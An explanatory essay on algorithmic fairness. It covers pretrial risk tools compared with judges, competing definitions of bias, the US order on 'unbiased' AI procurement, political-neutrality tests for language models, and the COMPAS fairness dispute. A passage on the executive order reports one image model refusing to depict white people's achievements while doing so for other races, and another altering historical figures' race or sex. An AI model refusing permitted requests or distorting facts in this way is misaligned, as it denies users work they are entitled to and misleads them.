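The New York data offer some evidence that the weights can matter in practice. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) examined the 25 judges who had heard the most cases. It tested whether any preferences and private information could justify each judge's decisions, assuming the judge predicted accurately. Different versions of the test let the judges' preferences depend on a defendant's race, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. At least 20% of the judges failed every version.

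The remaining judges weren't necessarily accurate, because the test only detects mistakes that no permitted preference could explain. The judges' clearest mistake was not distinguishing enough between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the range. A program would therefore be most useful for defendants at the two extremes, whose cases seem easiest to decide.

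Rambachan and Ludwig then simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. The rule did better for most of the weights they tried, but it brought no improvement or did worse when the weight on a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale. They compared the lowest plausible value of each policy, a conservative test that can miss a real gain. They also let the rule's release rate vary with the weights, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues held either jailing or missed hearings fixed. So the results don't contradict the original finding, but they show that replacing a judge who makes mistakes isn't an improvement under every set of weights.

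The test has its own version of the omitted payoff problem. Rambachan and Ludwig have to assume that a judge's preferences depend only on the characteristics they list. Without such a limit, one could justify any decision by supposing the judge thought it especially bad to jail that particular person. If a judge does care about something else, such as a defendant's family, the test can misclassify a decision based on that concern as a bad prediction.

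### What happens when judges can say no

The simulated gains also depend on someone carrying out every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't propose letting an algorithm decide, and said that in practice judges would use it as an aid and might not follow it.

New York now gives judges a release assessment based on an analysis of more than 1.6 million cases. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which runs it, describes three goals: less pretrial detention, high rates of court appearance, and smaller racial disparities. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design firm that worked on the tool, the team judged its fairness by comparing, across racial and ethnic groups, how often it recommended unconditional release and how often it gave a high-risk rating to people who went on to attend every hearing.

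Judges often ignore the recommendations of New York City's pretrial release assessment. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* (September 2025) covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of them. It did so in nearly 80% of felony cases, but judges followed those recommendations only about half the time when the charge was nonviolent and less than a third of the time when it was violent, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Judges were also more likely to ignore a release recommendation when the defendant was Black, as the study's co-author Joanna Weill discusses in Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*.

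Partial compliance can shrink the gains and also make one outcome worse than before. Suppose an algorithm recommends jailing 80 people whom judges would release and releasing 80 whom they would jail. If the judges accept every recommendation to jail but none to release, the number of people in jail rises from 264 to 344. Defendants would miss fewer hearings, but the new policy would no longer dominate the old one, because it jails more people.

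In Kentucky, only some cases came with algorithmic recommendations, so the economist Albright could isolate their effect on judges. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. But judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew. A constraint that equalises release rates in a simulation therefore can't guarantee equal rates when judges choose which recommendations to follow.

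A randomised trial reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence. It compared judges alone, judges with recommendations from a pretrial risk assessment, and the recommendations alone. The recommendations didn't make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following them automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to judges. The assessment was a simple points-based score, so the trial doesn't refute a simulation of a more sophisticated program in New York. But it is a good reason not to generalise from that simulation to the tools courts actually use.

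### Most overrides make decisions worse

Judges who override an algorithm might know something important that isn't in the file, or they might be bringing back the mistakes it was supposed to prevent. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined which is more common, using bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that had given judges a risk assessment for many years.

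They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants, but a judge releases only 700. If she agrees with its ranking and is only stricter, she will jail the 100 riskiest people it would have released. The defendants she releases will then have the same misconduct rate as the 700 the algorithm would release at a stricter threshold. If their misconduct rate is higher, her choices about whom to jail were worse than the algorithm's. Comparing them at the same release rate measures her skill separately from her strictness.

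By this test, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing whom to override at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records, so their advantage seems to come from information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight than the less successful judges on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk people after another defendant whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent crime while on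 release.

The skilled judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would therefore have to identify them by their results, which are also subject to selective labels. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved by extrapolating from judges who released more defendants.

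The New York study assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at using information that isn't in the file, which is risky if judges differ this much in skill. But Angelova and colleagues found skilled judges at every level of leniency, which makes a systematic error in the comparison less likely, at least if New York's judges are similar.

### Poor decisions without poor predictions

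A judge can make decisions that look inaccurate even if her predictions are perfect. She may face public criticism if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody will find out if she jails someone who would have come back to court. She therefore has a reason to jail people with alarming charges even when she correctly believes most of them are low risk. A researcher who scores her decisions by missed hearings would conclude that she can't tell who will turn up.

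Albright's results from Kentucky fit this explanation. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation can put some of the blame on the algorithm if something goes wrong, so the recommendation may change her decision without giving her new information about the defendant.

Incentives probably don't explain the whole gap in New York. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict, from the facts in the file, whom the judges would release. Releasing people in the order this program predicted would have worked much better than the judges' real decisions. A consistent fear of releasing people with violent charges would also have shaped this program's predictions, so it can't account for the difference. The researchers conclude that the judges were responding to irrelevant details that varied from case to case.

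If the algorithm dominates the judges on the public's goals, and the list of goals is complete, the public is worse off under the judges whether they predict badly or protect their reputations. The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Better forecasts help a judge who misjudges risk, but a judge who already knows the risk may need protection from political backlash or a different way of being held to account.

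### Which humans the algorithm has to beat

The studies of judges show how much human accuracy can vary within a single courthouse, and it also depends on how researchers set up the comparison. News reports often treat it as a fixed number when they compare an algorithm with it.

The computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants. On average they were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica had criticised, was right 65% of the time. Many readers concluded that the program was no better than untrained people.

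*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a replication that got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But the original participants were told after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely are. When the researchers removed this feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. People also did worse than the algorithms when both had more facts about each defendant. The original experiment gave people short, tidy descriptions and immediate feedback, which made them look more accurate than they might be in a courtroom.

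Even the New York study compared a new algorithm with judges who already had a simpler one. The judges received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which asked, for instance, whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also outperformed the judges, though the machine-learning algorithm's gain was 25% larger. A county that has no risk assessment might therefore get most of the benefit from a simple formula, while one that already uses a good formula should expect a much smaller gain from replacing it.

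## What "unbiased" means in statistics, psychology, ethics and government policy

A county that accepts the New York results could conclude that an algorithm would make fewer mistakes than its judges. To conclude that the algorithm would also be less biased, the county needs a definition of bias, and experts in different fields would give it different ones. Many experts never define the word. *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) cites a 2020 analysis of research on bias in language technology, which found that most of the papers did not critically examine what counts as bias.

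To compare the main senses of "unbiased", imagine a bail tool that scores 2,000 defendants, half from the east of a county and half from the west. It estimates each person's chance of missing court as either 10% or 40%, and the court jails everyone who scores 40%. Suppose we also know what each defendant would do if released.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 10% and released | 500, of whom 50 would miss court | 800, of whom 80 would miss court |
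| Scored 40% and jailed | 500, of whom 200 would miss court | 200, of whom 80 would miss court |
| Average score | 25% | 16% |
| Share who would miss court | 25% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 300 / 750 = 40% | 120 / 840 = 14% |

### Right on average

In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its expected value and the true value of what it estimates. The bail tool is unbiased in this sense because, in both the east and the west, its average score matches the share of people who would miss court.

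An estimator that is unbiased in this sense can still be less accurate than a biased one. Its average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance, which measures how much its estimates scatter. Suppose defendants with a certain case file miss court 20% of the time. Half the judges estimate 10% and half estimate 30%, so the judges are unbiased as a group, but each is wrong by ten percentage points, a squared error of 100. A program that always estimates 25% is biased by five points, and its squared error is 25.

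Edenberg and Wood point out that statistical bias also doesn't account for faults in the underlying data. The hospital program that predicted spending was nearly unbiased as an estimate of cost, but it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

### The assumptions that make learning possible

Suppose a county's records show that 10% of older defendants with clean records miss court, compared with 20% of young defendants with clean records and 30% of older defendants who have missed a hearing before. The records include no young defendants who have missed a hearing before. The risk for such a defendant would be 40% if being young adds ten percentage points to a person's risk, or 60% if being young doubles it.

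Both rules fit the records perfectly, so the program needs an assumption to choose between them, which computer scientists call an inductive bias. As Johnson argues, every program that learns needs such assumptions, so nobody can sensibly promise a tool that is unbiased in this sense. An inductive bias can still be wrong, and the county would find out once it had released enough young defendants who had previously missed a hearing.

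### Cognitive bias and noise

Psychologists use "bias" for systematic errors in human judgement, often caused by mental shortcuts. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms can reduce or eliminate these errors because they rely on statistical predictors instead. He also says algorithms eliminate noise, the unwanted variability in people's judgements, and so prevent some unequal treatment.

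Sunstein (2023), in *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, names several such errors. Bail judges show "Current Offense Bias", the tendency to put too much weight on the present charge, and "Mugshot Bias", in which a defendant's photograph sways them. Doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack show "Current Symptom Bias" and "Demographic Bias".

Whether a pattern of decisions shows cognitive bias also depends on the objective. Suppose people charged with assault and people charged with shoplifting are equally likely to miss court, but judges jail 40% of the first group and 15% of the second. If the judges' only job is to prevent missed hearings, they are giving the charge too much weight. If they must also consider how dangerous each defendant is, the same pattern might not be a mistake.

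The imagined tool can avoid both faults, since it can give the charge exactly as much weight as past cases justify and always gives the same file the same score. But Sunstein's claim about noise applies only within a single program. If one court scores people by age and another by their record of missed hearings, two identical defendants can still get different results.

### Unequal results for groups

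The tool does badly if bias means unequal results for groups. Of the people who would have come back to court, it jails 40% in the east and 14% in the west. It also sorts 80% of westerners correctly but only 65% of easterners. It is therefore free of statistical and cognitive bias but biased in its results. (Other tests of fairness compare other rates, and the tool passes some of them.)

These results can arise without prejudice or bad arithmetic. Easterners are more likely to miss court, so more of them score 40%, and most people who score 40% would have turned up. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm free of cognitive bias can still perpetuate discrimination if its inputs are based on discrimination or if discrimination has affected the outcome it predicts.

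### Taking part in an injustice

Whether the unequal results are unjust depends partly on why easterners miss court. Officials may once have forced Black residents to live in the east and then run few buses there, so that people still struggle to reach the courthouse. Or the east may be a beach resort whose defendants are tourists who fly home before their hearings. The table would be the same in both cases, but many more people would call the tool biased in the first, because it would add jail to a disadvantage that an earlier injustice created.

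Edenberg and Wood argue that this is usually what the public means by algorithmic bias. Danks and London defend using the word "bias" neutrally for any deviation from a standard. Edenberg and Wood object that if every deviation is a bias, no system can be free of bias, and companies can dismiss requests for unbiased algorithms as requests for "round squares".

The neutral sense is still useful to people who have to repair a system. Danks and London distinguish biases that come from the training data, the information a program uses, how it processes that information, its use in a new setting, and how people interpret its output. An engineer who hears only that the bail tool is unjust doesn't know which of these to fix. In the first version of the story, the best remedy may be providing a bus. Edenberg and Wood also concede that talking about justice instead of bias can start endless debates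 about what justice requires, which companies can use as an excuse to do nothing.

A system can also contribute to an injustice without giving or denying anyone anything. Edenberg and Wood describe the researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between allocative and representational harms. A woman getting a lower credit limit than her husband despite their shared finances is an allocative harm. Representational harms reinforce a group's lower status, as when a system writes "athlete" for men but "female athlete" for women. They matter especially for language models, which mostly produce words rather than decisions.

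### When profit is the standard

Economists have another definition, which takes some objective of the decision-maker as legitimate and counts only departures from it as bias. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias take this form. He traces the idea to Gary Becker, who in 1957 described discrimination as a taste that employers indulge at the expense of their profits.

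Suppose a lender earns $200 on each repaid loan and loses $800 on each default. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%, so it maximises profit by lending to everyone above that level and no one below it. If most easterners are below 80%, the lender will refuse most easterners and still count as unbiased. It would be biased if it refused an easterner with an 85% chance of repaying, whose loan has an expected profit of $50, and lent the money to a westerner with an 82% chance, whose loan has an expected profit of $20.

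Now suppose the lender is a public bank whose objective is to help as many first-time buyers as possible without losing money overall. Refusing everyone below 80% would then depart from that objective, because the bank could use profits from its safest customers to cover losses on loans to riskier ones. The decisions are the same in both cases, but whether they are biased depends on the objective someone assigns to the lender.

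Kasy gives two examples of how strange the results can be. In one, a company uses an algorithm to promote people according to their predicted contribution to profit. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system isn't discriminatory, because it maximises profit as intended. In the other, a university uses lower cut-offs for underrepresented groups, and an auditor calls its system biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

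He calls this a successful "ideological sleight of hand", because the word "fairness" is used to protect the interests of the company's owners. He would instead ask how decisions affect people's welfare. His criticism is strongest when the objective is private profit. A court's objective of getting defendants to return serves the public, including victims and many defendants, so errors measured against it harm others besides the decision-maker. But even this objective leaves out the harm that jail does.

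### Whether New York's judges are biased

Whether people count as biased depends just as much on the definition. Sunstein once wrote that he knew of no proof of disparate treatment or disparate impact by bail judges. These are the two main forms of discrimination in American law. Disparate treatment generally requires evidence that someone intended to discriminate. Disparate impact means that a practice harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intention. In 1971, the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job.

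Arnold and colleagues offer evidence of disparate impact, which they measure by comparing the release rates of white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. New York City's judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants, and disparate impact accounts for about 4.2 points (62%) of that gap. By the study's most conservative estimate, 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

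The researchers got around the selective labels problem by extrapolating from judges with high release rates to estimate each racial group's average risk. They then used those averages to adjust every judge's release rates. They did not restrict the comparison to people with similar charges and criminal records, because relying on such facts can itself cause disparate impact. That restriction would have reduced the 4.2 points by 0.7.

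Sunstein's remark could still be right about disparate treatment, since Arnold and colleagues don't try to prove intent. They say that a gap of this kind would probably be necessary to win a disparate impact case, but perhaps not sufficient.

Their measure includes accurate statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats a group more harshly because its members really are riskier on average, so it would also count against the imagined tool. Among people who would appear in court, the tool releases 60% of easterners and 86% of westerners, and among those who wouldn't, it releases 20% and 50%. Weighted by the number of people in each category, these two gaps average about 27 percentage points, out of a total gap of 30. But the tool is unbiased by Becker's definition, because the court couldn't use its scores to pick a better set of people to jail.

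These figures show that a reformer can't fairly use Arnold and colleagues' definition to call judges biased and then switch to a statistical one to call the replacement unbiased. Because the figures are invented, they aren't evidence about real tools.

### Whether calling a system biased needs a special justification

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that some people who call algorithms biased are themselves doing something wrong. It describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because it worsens an unjust inequality.

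According to this argument, calling an algorithm biased, at least in a law, a guideline or a protest, is a moral demand that the bank fix the algorithm, stop using it or compensate people. On this view, people who try to exert power over others in this way may demand only what nobody could reasonably reject. Otherwise they are pushing others around, like someone who demands that a stranger keep the Sabbath.

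The paper next argues that the usual accounts of algorithmic bias rest on two controversial ideas. One is an egalitarian view of justice, on which certain inequalities are unjust. The other is that anyone who contributes to an unjust outcome does wrong, even if their part is small and innocent. A person could reason well, know all the evidence, have good motives and still reject either idea, so it would be wrong to impose a definition of bias that depends on them. The paper instead proposes that an algorithm is biased only if one can publicly justify the claim that using it would wrongfully cause or worsen unjust inequalities.

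The paper argues that using "biased" only as a description, for instance to mean that a program is less accurate for one group, does not avoid the problem, because listeners will hear an accusation anyway. It adds that if they stopped hearing one, a valuable social norm against discrimination would weaken. The paper also applies a strict standard for reasonable disagreement. Some vaccine mandates would pass the test, for example, because people who reject them have made a mistake or lack evidence.

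Edenberg and Wood's discussion of the philosopher John Rawls suggests a reply. Rawls also thought that coercive power needs a justification that people with different moral views can recognise. But he believed such people already share some convictions, such as that racial discrimination is unjust and that institutions should treat people as free and equal. A critic of the bail tool could appeal to those convictions without a theory of how to distribute wealth. Even someone who cares only about liberty has reason to object when a court needlessly jails 40% of the easterners who would have come back.

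This reply works better for jail than for loans, since fewer people think anyone has a right to a loan. A critic of the bank may need a premise about inequality that some reasonable people reject.

The argument also understates the power of whoever uses the algorithm. If reasonable people disagree about whether the bail tool's errors are acceptable, the critic may not be entitled to impose a definition of bias on the county. But by the same reasoning, the county may not be entitled to jail people based on the tool's scores, which is a much greater use of power. Officials who declare a system unbiased and make others comply with their definition should also have to justify doing so.

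### The US government's definition for language models

The US government now has a definition of "unbiased" AI. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

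The order gives examples of what it is meant to prevent. One AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for other races. Distorting historical facts would count as bias under many definitions.

The order's account of DEI also includes incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" into models. Some researchers use these concepts to explain how biased decisions arise. A model could presumably still describe such research accurately, since the first principle requires truthful answers, but the order doesn't specify how accurate description differs from "incorporation."

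The order's neutrality requirement is also partly about disclosure. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. Vendors can comply by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. A model with an open political slant could therefore satisfy this part of the rule.

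Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, and his memorandum, M-26-04, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary document about the model, system or data
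- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the office extends it. It mentions comparing a model's answers to pairs of political prompts as one possible test, but sets no passing score.

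Agencies therefore must decide for themselves what neutrality requires. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* introduced a contract clause under which a system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." Contractors must test for bias and check each year that they still comply. If they don't fix a problem, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

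This clause is broader than the executive order, which forbids manipulating answers in favour of dogmas. Read literally, the clause would stop a model from favouring the view that vaccines work over the view that they don't, which conflicts with truth-seeking. The same document also defines algorithmic bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness" in AI outcomes, and links it to the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. A contractor's model could pass a test of political neutrality and still be biased in this sense.

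The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had more trouble with its own AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC called the provision technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. It complained that the draft referred to "objectivity" and "scientific inquiry" without explaining how developers should measure them.

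Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the agency then issued its rules ahead of formal rulemaking, effective 19 October, with some of the changes industry had asked for. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that later that month the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles.

### Neutrality as equal approval

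*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, partly because people judge neutrality subjectively. But it also argues that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight ways to approximate it.

Stray (2025) argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a neutral model can still change people's political views. A model trained to have no effect on how people vote would learn to hide or distort any fact that might change a voter's mind. Stray describes an experiment in which conversations with several models moved people towards voting for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. In his view, that shift isn't evidence of bias unless the models used unfair means, such as leaving out important information.

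He proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. On a controversial question, the neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' approval of an answer, each from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer if another has at least as much approval from both sides and more from one. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. The first step is needed because an answer that everybody hates also has a gap of zero.

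They tested the idea on 7,434 Americans, using 20 issues and 200 questions that they mostly adapted from Reddit posts. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one AI answer about each. The table gives average approval across all issues. The first five rows cover models' ordinary answers, and the last three cover answers that the researchers asked GPT to write from a particular standpoint.

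| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answers were almost perfectly balanced, but both sides liked the two-paragraph answers more. The two-paragraph format came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of issues. Each side's approval of these answers was on average less than 10% below its approval of an answer that took its own side. Abortion was an exception, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all, and one wrote that there are "not two sides" to the question of school vouchers.

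The definition depends on who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest including any position that enough people hold, even if the arguments for it are weak, with exceptions for cases such as incitement to violence. They acknowledge the objection that treating both sides equally can preserve an existing imbalance of power. They reply that equal approval gives a minority more weight than its numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

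### How AI companies measure political bias

The companies measure bias by how a model answers, not by whether the public approves. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, written from perspectives that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A second model marks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Even OpenAI's own reference answers didn't get a perfect score.

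Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives. A model is even-handed if it answers both requests in a pair with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Of the models available at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, which is a concern because it was also one of the models tested, but GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

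Stray and colleagues criticise the companies for using opaque, proprietary tests, considering only the American left and right, and not asking human readers. The complaint about opaque tests is unfair to Anthropic, which published its questions and marking instructions. The complaint about considering only left and right is more serious. In their own data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty didn't fit neatly on a line from liberal to conservative, so a model could be balanced between the parties but not between the sides of a particular issue.

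### One question, several verdicts

Stray and colleagues' study included the question "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" A model could give only the defenders' case, give both sides' cases, or decline to answer. The table applies each definition to these three responses.

| Definition | Defenders' case only | Both sides' cases | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Passes if the user prompted the slant or can readily see it | Passes if it is truthful | Unclear |
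| Department of Energy clause | Passes only if the question is an explicit request for one side | Passes | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Loses marks for uneven coverage unless the user asked for one side | Does well | Loses marks |
| Anthropic, even-handedness | Passes if the model argues the opposite case equally well when asked | Passes if the opposite question gets similar treatment | Counts as a refusal |
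| Stray and colleagues | Fails, because one side is likely to approve much more | Probably the best of the three | Fails if another answer pleases both sides more |

The sharpest disagreement is about the one-sided answer. Taken literally, the question is a request for reasons why affirmative action isn't racist, so the defenders' case answers it directly. But the user may well think it is racist and want a debate. Three of the definitions depend on which the user meant. Anthropic's main measure can avoid this problem because two one-sided answers can be even-handed as a pair. Maximum equal approval applies to each answer separately, so a good answer to the opposite question can't make up for a one-sided answer to this one.

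Truthfulness alone can't settle whether affirmative action is racist, because people also disagree about what racism is. If racism means treating people differently by race, affirmative action that considers race is racist by definition, but if it means keeping a disadvantaged group down, defenders can say that affirmative action does the opposite. A model's answer that uses either definition without saying so favors one side, even if every statement in it is true.

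The definitions could also give different verdicts on the balanced answer if it contained a factual mistake that readers on both sides found plausible. The answer would fail the government's truth-seeking principle but could still receive the highest equal approval. Stray and colleagues expect readers to reject misleading arguments, which would push answers towards the truth, but they leave testing this to future research.

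## Statistical tests of fairness and why they conflict

Tests of political neutrality conflict partly because they are vague. Statistical tests of fairness for decisions are exact, since most compare rates from the four-cell table, but they also conflict. This conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over the risk score COMPAS.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe sold to courts, rates people's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10. In May 2016, ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked who was arrested again within two years, and counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new arrest.

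| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later arrested again. Among those with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the danger posed by Black defendants and understate the danger posed by white defendants.

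Northpointe replied in July 2016 with a report by three of its researchers, which looked at how often flagged defendants were arrested again. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more so for Black defendants. The company argued that ProPublica had ignored a difference in base rates. Overall, 51% of the Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

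Both sides' figures follow from the table, but the table has a flaw. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites a later finding that ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people with no new arrest but not to people with one. This inflated the base rates of new arrest and the positive predictive values. It didn't affect the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people with no new arrest.

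ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and later behaviour. Using newer methods to match and weight similar people, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai estimate that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19%. But their summary of the data doesn't list the number of earlier arrests as a variable, so part of that gap may reflect criminal records.

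### Six tests applied to one tool

The bail tool imagined earlier scores 1,000 easterners and 1,000 westerners at either 10% or 40% and flags everyone at 40%. It passes two of the six most common tests.

| Test | What must be equal in both groups | East | West | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all people whom the tool flags | 50% | 20% | Fails |
| Equal true positive rates | Of people who would miss court, the share whom it flags | 80% | 50% | Fails |
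| Equal false positive rates | Of people who would appear, the share whom it flags | 40% | 14% | Fails |
| Equalised odds | Both the true and the false positive rate | 80% and 40% | 50% and 14% | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Of people whom it flags, the share who would miss court | 40% | 40% | Passes |
| Calibration within groups | At each score, the share who would miss court must match the score | 10% and 40% | 10% and 40% | Passes |

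ProPublica's complaint was that COMPAS failed equalised odds. Northpointe's defence was that it came close to predictive parity.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the only one of the six tests that needs no information about outcomes. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give this as a reason why many legal and professional frameworks use it, in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. Its weakness is that even a perfectly accurate program fails it whenever the groups' base rates differ (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025, *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*).

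Equal true positive rates are also called "equal opportunity", which makes most sense when being flagged benefits the person. Napolitano imagines a program that screens the CVs of 100 candidates with blue shoes, 50 of them qualified, and 100 with red shoes, 20 of them qualified. With a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, it recommends 40 of the qualified blue-shoe candidates and 16 of the qualified red-shoe candidates, so every qualified person has the same chance of being recommended. In court, being flagged harms the defendant. The defendants with most to lose from a mistake are those who would have appeared, and their chance of being wrongly flagged depends on the false positive rate.

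Predictive parity and calibration within groups are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues describe calibration in words but give the formula for predictive parity. Calibration applies to each score separately, while predictive parity pools everyone at or above the threshold. Suppose a court flags everyone who scores at least 40%. In one group, everyone flagged scores 40%. In another, half of those flagged score 40% and half score 80%. If the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, the positive predictive value is 40% in the first group and 60% in the second.

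### The identity behind the conflict

The conflict between ProPublica's test and Northpointe's follows from counting. For a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, TPR is the true positive rate, FPR is the false positive rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

1. The outcome occurs for *pN* people, so the program makes TPR × *pN* correct flags.
2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
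3. The number of false alarms is therefore TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. The outcome does not occur for (1 − *p*)*N* people. Dividing the false alarms by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

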